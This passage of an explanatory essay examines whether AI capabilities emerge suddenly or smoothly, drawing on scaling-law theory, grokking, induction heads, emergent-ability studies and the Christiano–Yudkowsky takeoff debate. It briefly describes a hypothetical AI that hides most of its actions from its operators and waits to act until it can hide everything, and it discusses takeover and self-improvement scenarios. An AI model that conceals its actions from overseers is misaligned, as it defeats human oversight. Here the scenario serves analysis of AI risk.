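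The hard part of the proof was showing that the neurons don't interfere with one another. Ren and colleagues found that very small neurons barely affect one another, and that once a neuron has fitted a feature, that feature disappears from the residual and no longer attracts other neurons. A network with m neurons can learn roughly m features, up to a logarithmic factor, so its error eventually levels off. With b = 1, doubling the number of neurons would roughly halve the remaining error. In a simulation with 1,024 features and b = 0.8, the staircases again merged into a smooth curve. The theory predicted that halving the error would take about eight times as much computing, and the simulated networks did slightly better.

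### From features to the skills of language models

The idea behind this proof came from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which tried to explain the scaling laws of real models. It proposed that knowledge comes in discrete units, or "quanta", which a model either has or lacks. A quantum could be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. On this account, models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and the k-th one helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), for some positive number α. If every quantum lowers the error equally on the predictions that need it, a model with the first n quanta has a remaining error proportional to n^(−α). If each quantum also takes up the same number of weights, the error is proportional to the number of weights raised to the power −α.

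Michaud and colleagues first built a task to which this account clearly applied. It had 500 subtasks, and in each one the network had to determine whether three particular positions in a 100-bit string held an odd or even number of ones. The network has to learn which positions matter, and finding two of the three doesn't help because the third bit can always flip the answer, so each subtask is close to all-or-nothing. The subtasks appeared in the data with power-law frequencies. Larger networks solved more of them, roughly in order of frequency, and the average error fell smoothly.

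The evidence from language models was much less clear. In the Pythia family, whose members differ mainly in size, a tenfold increase in size lowered the average error by about 17 percent. Michaud and colleagues found that the error on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but the error on most tokens fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions depend on several quanta, much as many genes influence a person's height. This explanation could well be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any gradual curve can be described as a sum of small jumps. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

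Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, combined the quanta account with the a × b dynamics. In the model, each skill has its own pair of weights and is learned along an S-curve, at a speed proportional to how often the skill occurs in the data. They adjusted one number to match a two-layer network learning a single odd-or-even skill. The model then predicted when a network training on five such skills would learn each one. It made similar predictions for larger datasets and wider networks.

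This result shows that an abrupt gain can be predictable, which matters for the argument about thresholds. Anyone who knew how often each skill occurred and had measured the first transition could have predicted when the others would happen. But nobody has a complete list of a language model's skills or their frequencies.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the quanta account gives the right formula for total error. They trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion weights on 100 to 400 million tokens, with many passes over the same text. Chinchilla, a standard scaling law, adds one term for model size to another for data, which implies that extra data helps small and large models equally. In these experiments, extra data helped the large models more. A formula derived from quanta, with one fewer adjustable number than Chinchilla,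 missed the measured error by about 0.013 on average, compared with 0.027 for Chinchilla. SoftQ, a variant with an adjustable transition between being limited by model size and being limited by data, missed by 0.008.

That is a success for the quanta account at small scale, but a formula that fits the total error well is only indirect evidence that individual features are learned in jumps. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* describes a mathematical model of data that produces smooth power laws in two ways. The data may contain many separate subtasks whose sizes follow a power law, or one large continuous structure may dominate the data. In the continuous case, even individual features could be learned gradually.

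### When one jump would stand out

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured how much averaging across tasks smooths out sudden drops in error. They trained a network on 64 odd-or-even tasks of varying frequency. The error on each task collapsed within a short period, but the transition in the average error was 22.6 times as broad as the typical task's.

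Averaging over features does little to smooth the error curve if there are only a few of them. With ten equally strong features, the error would fall in ten visible steps, each a tenth of the total. So a narrow test that depends on one or two features may well show a jump even if everything else improves gradually. General ability would jump for this reason only if it also depended on a handful of features, and a system that can write code, explain proofs and follow a conversation presumably uses far more.

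Many features could also behave like a single feature by arriving together. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) shows that this can happen in networks with more than two layers, a single output and small starting weights. If a linear approximation can partly capture the features, they all begin to affect the output at once. (Ren and colleagues assume features that a linear approximation can't capture at all, so the two results don't conflict.) At this stage the network has learned only a crude linear approximation to the whole target. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that deep networks always learn in neat stages, but it isn't evidence that advanced skills arrive together.

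Depth also strongly affects how long a plateau lasts. If the small layers start at a scale of 0.01, Rawal and DeWeese's formula gives a plateau of about 5 units of time with two small layers, 100 with three and 10,000 with four, ignoring constant factors. A long period without progress is therefore weak evidence that a network will never learn something.

A dominant feature would stand out even among thousands of others. With b = 2 in Ren and colleagues' formula, the first feature alone removes 92 percent of the error. But for any b, the strongest feature is also learned first. Strong features produce the large jumps, so these appear early in training and in small models. If no other effect mattered, anyone training a frontier model would already be past the largest jumps, and the remaining ones would keep getting smaller.

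Features differ in difficulty as well as strength. Minniti and colleagues propose that the time needed to learn a feature is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by the fraction of examples that need it. A feature that a fifth of all examples need, but that is 1,000 times as hard as an ordinary one, would be learned at time 1,000 ÷ 0.2 = 5,000, along with ordinary features that only one example in 5,000 needs. By then most of the visible progress is over and the error curve looks flat, but a fifth of the examples suddenly improve at once. The theory therefore allows a large, late jump if a widely useful feature is also unusually hard to learn.

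### Features that others depend on

How hard a skill is to learn can also change during training. Computing the eighth power of a number may be hard for a network to learn directly, but much easier once it can square, because squaring three times gives the answer. *What do Language Models Learn and When? (2026)* points out that the original quanta account treats skills as independent additions and explains little about how one depends on another.

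Minniti and colleagues built a set of 32 tasks to study such dependence. Each task combined a part of its own with a part that all 32 shared. On the task they show in detail, the error fell to a plateau of half a bit when the network learned the task's own part. It stayed there until the network learned the shared part, then fell sharply. If many tasks are on such plateaus at once because the network lacks the same feature, learning that feature completes all of them.

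This way for the averaging to fail seems the most relevant to a sudden gain in general ability. An obvious candidate for the shared part is a model's ability to notice and fix its own mistakes, which almost every long task requires. A model might know enough to do a thousand jobs but fail at most of them because it doesn't recover from errors. If it learned to do so over a short stretch of training, it could become useful at all of those jobs at about the same time. Whether error repair is a single feature in this sense is unknown, and it may well be many smaller skills that improve separately.

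Three things make it less likely that many tasks will improve at once when a network learns a feature they share. A feature that many tasks need gets a training signal from all of them, so the network tends to learn it early unless it is very hard. Tasks that also need other features won't improve until the network has learned those too, which spreads out the gains. And networks can learn a task without using the shared feature. When Minniti and colleagues made composite tasks five times as frequent as the simpler tasks they were built from, the network learned most of the composite tasks directly, before the simpler ones.

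### How little the average error reveals

A smooth error curve can hide the sudden arrival of an important skill, because average error weights a skill by how often it helps, not by how much people care about it. Suppose a model learns to find flaws in research plans, and this skill helps with one token in 100,000, lowering the error there by 3. The average error falls by 0.00003, too little to notice on a curve at about 2, even though the skill could matter more than everything else the model learned that month.

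On the other hand, people outside the company see only finished models, and a lot of learning happens between one and the next. In the b = 1 example, a run ten times as long as the one in the table would add 900 features, each removing at most 0.006 percent of the starting error. The new model would be better in hundreds of small ways, and its total improvement would lie on the old curve. The trend would break only if one of those features mattered far more than its effect on the error suggests, or if a change of method put the model on a different curve.

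### What proofs about small networks leave open

Ren and colleagues assume that feature strengths follow a power law, so their theorem shows that thousands of jumps can add up to a smooth curve, but it doesn't show that ordinary text has this structure. The proof also requires a two-layer network, features that don't overlap, and inputs of random noise with far more dimensions than there are features. Frontier models have many more layers, and they train on text, where features often occur together.

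A more basic difficulty in applying these results is that features have no agreed definition, so nobody can count the features in a frontier model, let alone work out which important ones are still missing and how hard they would be to learn. Imbue (2026), an AI company, lists a formal definition of the features that networks learn among the open problems of deep learning theory, along with solvable models of truly non-linear feature learning and a theory of the structure of natural data. Minniti and colleagues have not tried their method on a large language model, and they say complex skills may develop gradually or combine many half-learned routines.

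The proofs also assume that the target and the data stay the same throughout training. This is a reasonable approximation for next-token prediction, but not for reinforcement learning, where the data come from the model's own attempts and the features it learns next depend on which problems it can already sometimes solve. The results on two-layer networks do not limit how many problems could become solvable in succession, or how quickly this could happen.

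## Training experiments on abilities that appear suddenly

The proofs about small networks allow for a large, late jump in ability, but they can't establish whether language models ever make one. Researchers have looked for jumps by comparing finished models of different sizes, and by testing one model repeatedly while it trains. These two methods can give different results. If every model, large or small, gains a skill abruptly during training, the finished models all have it, and comparing them reveals no jump.

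### Abilities that appear with size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They plotted published test results against the amount of computation used in training, with one point for each model.

The smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, but the model with 13 billion weights did far better. Google's LaMDA family made the same jump at 68 billion weights. On MMLU, whose questions cover 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did clearly better. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test about the meanings of words.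 GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause, but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, beat guessing without a major change in design. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list.

The points on these charts are far apart. The MMLU models that failed used about 10^22 arithmetic operations or fewer in training, and those that succeeded used 30 to 50 times as many, so scores could have risen steadily or suddenly in between. The threshold also isn't a fixed number of weights, since Chinchilla, with 70 billion, and Gopher, with 280 billion, both beat guessing after about the same amount of computing. And Wei and colleagues found that on six of the tasks, small models' error on the right answers was already falling while their scores stayed near chance.

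### Grokking

A network can also look as if it has failed for good and then succeed. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network with about 400,000 weights on division in clock arithmetic, where the numbers wrap around after 96. They represented each number with an arbitrary symbol and showed the network half of the table of answers. Within 1,000 training steps it got nearly all of that half right, but it did no better than chance on the other half. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000, and came close to perfect only around step one million. They called this delayed success grokking.

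The researchers had chosen the settings to make the delay as visible as possible. For this run they turned off weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights towards zero and had helped their other networks a great deal. When they gave networks more of the table to learn from, the scores on the two halves rose much closer together in time. The climb took up most of the run, and it looks sudden only on a logarithmic time axis.

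In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in networks that learn from images, language and molecules, and removed it from networks that learn arithmetic. They traced the delay to a mismatch in how the training error and the test error depend on the overall size of the weights. Grokking is therefore good evidence that a flat test score doesn't prove training has failed. But the long delay comes from particular training conditions, and the network learns only one narrow skill.

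### Induction heads

The broadest documented sudden change happens early in the training of ordinary language models, when they form induction heads. These models are transformers, networks whose attention heads fetch information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". This works for any pair of tokens, including names that never occurred in the training data.

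*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It tracked a broad form of in-context learning, the ability to pick up patterns from the input without any change in the weights. The measure was how much lower a model's error was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th, where the model has less text to look back on. This gain was below 0.15 before 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and so many predictions changed at once that there is a visible bump in the total training error.

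The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strong in small models. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form induction heads, because they require two heads in different layers, and it gained little from longer context. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that one layer was enough, the improvement appeared in one-layer models too. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the gain. For the largest models, they had only a correlation, based on 15 snapshots of each training run, and some other mechanism may have formed at the same time.

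### How a score can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most emergent abilities come from the way researchers score the answers. As in LeCun's objection, small chances of error multiply over a long answer. If a test gives credit only when every token is right, a small, steady rise in accuracy per token can therefore make the score shoot up. Take an answer with 20 steps:

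| Chance that each step is right | Steps right on average | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 98% | 19.6 | 67% |

Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test with 50 such questions, the model in the top row would score zero more than half the time and appear to have no ability at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion weights. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps in two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition became smooth curves. When they kept the strict score but asked many more questions, even the smallest model got some answers entirely right. They also found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, occurred under two scoring methods. One requires an exact match, and the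 other gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. Under the second method, if that probability rises from 49 to 51 percent on a question with two options, the score changes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden quantity rises smoothly with the logarithm of model size while a pass-or-fail score jumps from 0 to 1.

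This explains a large share of the published jumps, but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, and scored them by the probability they assigned to the right option. Although this score is continuous, it stayed flat until a model's error on ordinary text fell below a certain level. Quanta Magazine also reported that other scientists thought Schaeffer and colleagues had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

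### Why partial credit doesn't help the user

A program with 18 correct steps out of 20 is of little use to someone who needs it to work. Between the second and third rows of the table, the share of usable answers rises from one in eight to two in three, which could easily decide whether the model is worth using. The threshold is real for that user even though nothing jumped inside the model. But the work of Schaeffer and colleagues implies that anyone who had measured the accuracy of single steps could have predicted it.

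The point at which a model becomes useful also depends on the length of the task. At 98 percent per step, a model gets half of all 34-step answers right, and at 99 percent it gets half of all 69-step answers right. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length of answer it can manage. So steady progress on single steps would carry a model past many separate thresholds, short tasks first and long ones later, with no one moment at which everything becomes possible. (An agent that can check and repair its steps would cross them sooner.)

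### Luck between training runs

Nearly all of the charts in this dispute show one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each size, varying the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its data. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

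The networks mostly split into a group that could do the task and a group that couldn't. As size increased, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. No network with fewer than three layers scored highly, and most runs with three layers still failed. With only one run at each size, performance rose smoothly for some random seeds and jumped suddenly for others. The split also remained under a continuous score, so it isn't the kind of artefact that Schaeffer and colleagues described.

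If 10, 50 and 90 percent of training runs learn an ability at three successive model sizes, a developer who trains one model at each size will usually see a jump, but the size at which it appears depends largely on chance. This matters for frontier models, which are too expensive to train many times. A company could miss an ability at one size and be surprised by it at the next, even though the odds of learning it had been rising steadily.

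Zhao and colleagues also studied MMLU, the broadest case on Wei and colleagues' list. They took a trained model with 500 million weights, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5 percent MMLU questions in the mixture, nearly every run scored close to zero. With 10 percent, some runs still scored near zero and the rest reached at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options. The runs differed in whether the model had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer.

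This offers a mundane explanation of how scores in 57 subjects could rise together. The subjects share an answer format, and a model that can't use the format will do poorly in all of them, whatever it has learned. The format is probably only part of the explanation, because the small models in Wei and colleagues' charts scored at the level of guessing, not near zero. Retraining a damaged model is also quite different from training one from scratch.

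### Jumps hidden under smooth curves

Ren and colleagues proved that many jumps can add up to a smooth curve. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such jumps in trained models. Their method splits each change in the error by example and by the direction in which the weights moved, then groups examples whose error falls at the same time along the same direction.

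The first test used a network with 9 million weights that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary error curves separated the digits of the answer but did not isolate the skill of carrying a one. At most 51 percent of the examples in any of those groups needed a carry, compared with 97 percent in one group found by the new method. More than a third of the new method's groups changed suddenly after step 1,000, when the ordinary error curve had already gone flat. In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

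These jumps are along single directions in the space of weights, though. The total error on the same examples often fell smoothly, so a person using the model might not have noticed them. The experiment supports the theory that smooth learning consists of many small breakthroughs, at least in small models, but it doesn't show that large gains in usefulness will also appear suddenly.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, found a jump that is easier to see in the network's output. They trained a network with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. The average length of its correctly spelled words stayed near 1.5 characters for a long time and then rose to about 2.5, with no visible change in the overall error. Over the same period, the variety of misspelled words peaked and then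 collapsed. Hong and Hong claim that the scoring objection does not apply to these measures, but that seems doubtful. A word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so slow progress on single letters would make longer words appear rather suddenly, much as in the 20-step example.

### Long waits under reinforcement learning

The earlier example of a model choosing between a usual and an unusual approach implies long waits followed by jumps. Suppose training raises z, the number that sets the success rate, at a rate equal to the slope of the average score. If the model starts with one success in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 1,000 units of time to reach a success rate of 10 percent, then only 27 more to reach 90 percent. If it starts with one success in 100, reaching 10 percent takes about 95 units, and going from 10 to 90 percent still takes 27.

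If a model never solves a task during reinforcement learning, more training on that task alone doesn't help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested language models on a graph-search puzzle that the starting model never solved. Methods that give more frequent rewards, encourage varied attempts, or estimate how much each step contributed all failed. When easier versions of the puzzle were added to the training set, without changing the algorithm, the model eventually solved the hard version too.

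*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports what it calls the first case of grokking during reinforcement learning of a large language model. The experiment used DELTA, a set of related programming problems that separates one reasoning strategy from another. The model suddenly began to succeed after a long stretch of failure, but only under suitable training. Both experiments suggest that the choice of training problems, which developers control, strongly affects whether a jump happens.

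A model may give some warning before it first solves a problem. In a programming test, *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on 512 problems and sampled eight attempts at each problem in every round. It compared the model's uncertainty early in its answers with its uncertainty overall, and found that this comparison differed between problems the model was about to solve for the first time and those it would go on failing. The evidence is preliminary, and the version of the measure that best separated the two groups was chosen on the same data. Eight attempts are also too few to show reliably that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt will fail all eight about 43 percent of the time, so some of these jumps from zero are due to chance.

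The average score over many problems can still rise smoothly. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of problems that the model initially solves once in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. In the simple model above, each group's score jumps after roughly ten times as much training as the previous group's, so the average rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in training. With a finer spread of difficulties, these steps would become a straight line when training is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Researchers could predict that line by measuring the starting success rates.

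That calculation treats every problem as separate, but in the graph-search puzzles, practice on easy versions made the hard version learnable. If each group of solved problems raises the success rate on the next, the waits get shorter and the average can climb much faster than the straight line. How far this can continue is an open question, which experiments on a few families of puzzles and programs can't settle.

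### How broad the jumps were, and whether anyone could have forecast them

In-context learning is the best candidate in these experiments for a broad ability that appeared suddenly. It helps with almost any text in which something repeats, and by Olsson and colleagues' measure, more than three-quarters of the final gain came in one short window. But in large models that window came after only 1 or 2 percent of training, when the models could do little else. This fits the theory that widely useful features tend to appear early. The MMLU jump came later and covered more subjects, but the evidence for it comes from a few models separated by a large gap in computing, and part of the jump may be due to the answer format.

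Olsson and colleagues were surprised that in-context learning arrived so abruptly, but its timing has since proved quite regular. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) fitted a formula to training runs with different settings. If each update uses B passages of C tokens, induction heads form after about 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 tokens. For passages of 1,024 tokens, that is about 46 million tokens with 16 passages per update and 407 million with 512. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. Model size made no significant difference, so a developer could watch the jump in a small model before training a huge one.

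The formula doesn't hold in every setting. It implies that induction heads form after fewer updates when passages are longer. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found instead that the time before induction heads form grows with the square of the input length. A likely reason for the difference is that longer passages of real text contain more repetition to learn from. Both results help researchers forecast when a skill will appear, but only if they already know about the skill and can measure it.

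Models also learn skills in a fairly consistent order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tracked 91 small tasks, such as copying a word or turning "run" into "RUNNING", in models from four families with up to 13 billion weights. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models, where 1 would mean an identical order. In 54 of 76 cases, a model learned a combined task no earlier than the last of the tasks it was built from.

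The same experiment predicted how accuracy on a combined task would change during training from tasks that produced similar activity inside the model, without using any of the combined task's own scores during training. The predictions captured roughly 70 to 80 percent of the variation. This could be useful for monitoring a training run, but the method measures activity only on questions that the model answers correctly, so it can't predict when a skill that no model has yet will first appear. It can only reconstruct how a skill developed once some model has it.

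When existing models lack an ability, the better clues to whether later models will gain it are the accuracy of single steps and the share of small training runs that succeed. Both can rise well before the overall score does. Neither helps much if nobody has thought to test for the ability, or if the smaller models never succeed at any part of it.

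## The arguments for a jump and the record of past technologies

The training experiments found jumps in single skills, and the broadest jump came when the models could do little else. Forecasters have long argued about a much bigger jump, from AI that is clearly below human level at most kinds of work to AI that is far above it, with hardly any useful systems in between. Most of their arguments predate large language models. Some are weaker and others stronger when applied to networks that learn by gradient descent at a growing scale. How often past technologies have jumped is a separate question that historical data can partly answer.

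### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case against a big jump in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before the incredibly powerful one. The slightly worse AI would also be very powerful, so the world would already be changing fast when the more powerful one arrived.

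Christiano's test for this "slow takeoff" is that world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even the slow case would be much faster than current growth, since doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the dispute. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

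The argument against a jump is largely economic. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train a less powerful AI that still transformed the world, and collected the profits. AI Impacts makes a similar point about thresholds in usefulness. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money.

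Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for an intelligence explosion since the 1990s, responded line by line to Christiano's essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that every breakthrough has precursors but doubts that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology has even 10 percent of the effect. He gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, which added little to existing AI techniques but still broke the trend in how well programs played Go. He also points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

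The world around an AI can also contain thresholds. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that could hide 95 percent of what it did from its operators would still wait to act until it could hide everything. Regulation could meanwhile keep useful but imperfect systems out of most of the economy. Yudkowsky therefore expects world output to stay close to its trend until a sudden catastrophe.

Economic statistics will not distinguish these two views until very late, because both allow for years of fairly ordinary growth first. Events inside software companies fit Christiano's view better, since developers released a long series of useful, imperfect models before AI came to write most of the code at leading AI companies. Training at growing scale also makes slightly worse versions easy to get, because every large network has smaller counterparts and earlier snapshots. But a snapshot with nearly the same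 average error can lack a particular skill entirely, so Yudkowsky is right that similar technology does not guarantee similar usefulness.

### Apes and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a jump is human evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little visible difference, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships. The second increase took about seven million years, or 1.4% of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year.

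Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to make technology. Chimpanzees gained little from being slightly better at science or at passing on culture, so simple changes that would have improved these abilities could go unused for a long time. AI developers want useful systems, so they will make simple improvements as soon as they find them.

Yudkowsky argues that the abilities evolution produced matter more than the ones it selected for. Natural selection favoured brains that could chip handaxes and outwit rivals, and the same brains turned out to be able to build nuclear plants. In his view, a modest change therefore brings a huge gain in generality in at least one part of the space of possible minds. A reader commenting on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* makes the problem for Christiano more specific. The reader argues that if no simple change would have made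 chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, then our ancestors crossed a fairly sharp threshold, and ever larger neural networks might cross one too.

This argument is much weaker for networks trained on human text and tasks. Developers reward and test general ability directly, which evolution did not. AI Impacts notes that humans may also owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge rather than to vastly better individual brains. A language model gets a large part of that knowledge from its training data long before it matches a human researcher, so it doesn't have to repeat the step that may have mattered most for humans.

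In 2021 Yudkowsky conceded part of this. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he describes gradient descent as learning huge numbers of shallow patterns, which lets it cover wide areas without deep understanding. That makes intermediate systems more likely than they were in evolution, though he thought a deeper kind of generality might still arrive suddenly. But systems trained by gradient descent produced the proofs of 2026, which are hard to describe as shallow pattern-matching. The remaining argument for a jump comes from the theory of feature learning, which raises the possibility that a hard-to-learn feature shared by many tasks could still arrive late and improve all of them at once.

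### A missing algorithm and spare computing power

If intelligence depends on one simple idea, discovering it could bring a large jump. As evidence for such an idea, AI Impacts mentions that evolution found human intelligence quickly, and that the mental moves needed to play Go might cover much of what other intellectual work requires. But people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused a jump. Christiano adds that past AI applications depended relatively little on single key insights. Yudkowsky offers the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, as a counterexample.

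Deep learning may itself be the simple idea. If so, we have already made the discovery, and further progress would come mostly from computing power, data and many smaller improvements, so it would be more likely to be steady. The success of larger and larger networks makes this account more plausible than it was when forecasters first made the argument.

A related argument is that better software could suddenly put existing computing power to use. Training a model on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as generating one. A company that trained a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore use the same chips to generate about 300 billion tokens a day, if they were equally efficient at both jobs (they usually aren't). OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens in the 88-hour search that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the company could run eight such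 searches at once. By the same reasoning, whoever trained the first human-level model would already have enough hardware to run it as a very large workforce.

AI Impacts replies that software nearly always works like this. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Similarly, an AI company runs its new model on chips that were already running the previous one. Running many copies multiplies the effect of a jump in quality but doesn't cause the jump.

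This argument gets weaker for today's methods as scale grows, because developers already spend heavily on chips and have little unused hardware. But it gets stronger for a radically better method, which could do more on its first day if developers had more chips to run it on. Even then, the jump might look modest by AI Impacts' measure, because in a field already moving fast, a large gain equals only a few years of past progress.

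### The last part of the job

Steady progress in automating research would produce most of its acceleration at the very end if people still had to do whatever machines couldn't. If machines did a share f of some research instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, the research would go 1/(1 − f) times as fast. If f rose from zero by one percentage point a month, the research would go twice as fast after 50 months, ten times as fast after 90, and a hundred times as fast after 99. After 100 months, people would no longer be needed.

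A machine that can do a whole job will also be far better than people at parts of it. AI Impacts gives the example of a car that drives safely in all conditions, which might be much better than humans at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts doubts that this causes jumps, because people can usually use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers have done with navigation software. People also differ in skill and jobs differ in difficulty, so "human level" covers a wide range. But AI Impacts accepts that some strengths are hard to use this way, since a driver can't benefit from a computer's speed while the computer still drives badly.

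Of all these arguments, the one about missing skills is strengthened most when the system is a trained network. Trained systems are much better at some skills than others, because training works best on skills that a computer can check. For years they can do most of a job quickly and cheaply but still need a person because they lack a few skills. If a later model gains those skills, all of that speed becomes usable at once.

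Progress would then probably accelerate with no single break. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes early coding tools that speed up AI research slightly, later systems that help more, and near-human systems that do most of the work. The formula above also overstates the final speedup, because AI research includes experiments that take time however fast the researcher thinks.

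### Self-improvement and critical mass

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, the argument from self-improvement relies on a comparison with a nuclear reactor. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answers that there is a huge difference between a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001, where the factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Over 10,000 generations, a thousand neutrons dwindle to almost nothing at 0.999 but grow to about 22 million at 1.001.

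Yudkowsky is right that a small change in a feedback loop can determine whether it dies out or keeps growing, but the growth can still be slow. If each generation is 1.001 times the size of the last, a doubling takes almost 700 generations. That is quick in a nuclear reactor, where a generation lasts a fraction of a second, but if a generation were a three-month training run, one doubling would take over 170 years. A fast takeoff needs a growth factor well above one, a short generation time, or both.

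Deep learning weakens the oldest form of the argument, in which a program reads its own source code and rewrites it within hours. A neural network's abilities are in its weights, which no programmer wrote and nobody can simply edit to make it smarter, and training a new frontier model takes a lot of computing power and time. AI agents can still improve their tools, training data and methods faster than a new model can be trained. A fair starting objection, from AI Impacts, is that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely become a dominant force in the world, so we need evidence that this one is unusually strong.

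Before AI Impacts surveyed the arguments for a jump, Katja Grace, a researcher there, had found the debate disappointing because hardly anyone changed their mind. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) found none of the arguments very compelling, but thought she was probably missing something, since many people who had studied the question disagreed with her.

### Jumps in 38 trends

To find out how common jumps are, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from questions posted on Facebook and Quora, readers hoping for a cash reward, and a Google Images search for abrupt graphs. The researchers then looked for measures with usable data. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

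To measure each jump in years of past progress, the researchers treated the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly had another shape. According to AI Impacts' description of the method, they took the average rate of progress between two earlier points instead of fitting a curve to all of them. When progress seemed to have sped up, they usually waited for a third point before using the new rate. They called a jump robust if a researcher judged it to be a clear break from an established trend and not possibly the result of sparse or noisy data.

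| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years of past progress | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| At least 100 years, and robust | 14 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events produced the fourteen jumps in the bottom row, because one event can affect several trends. The events include the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first intercontinental missile.

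### The atomic bomb

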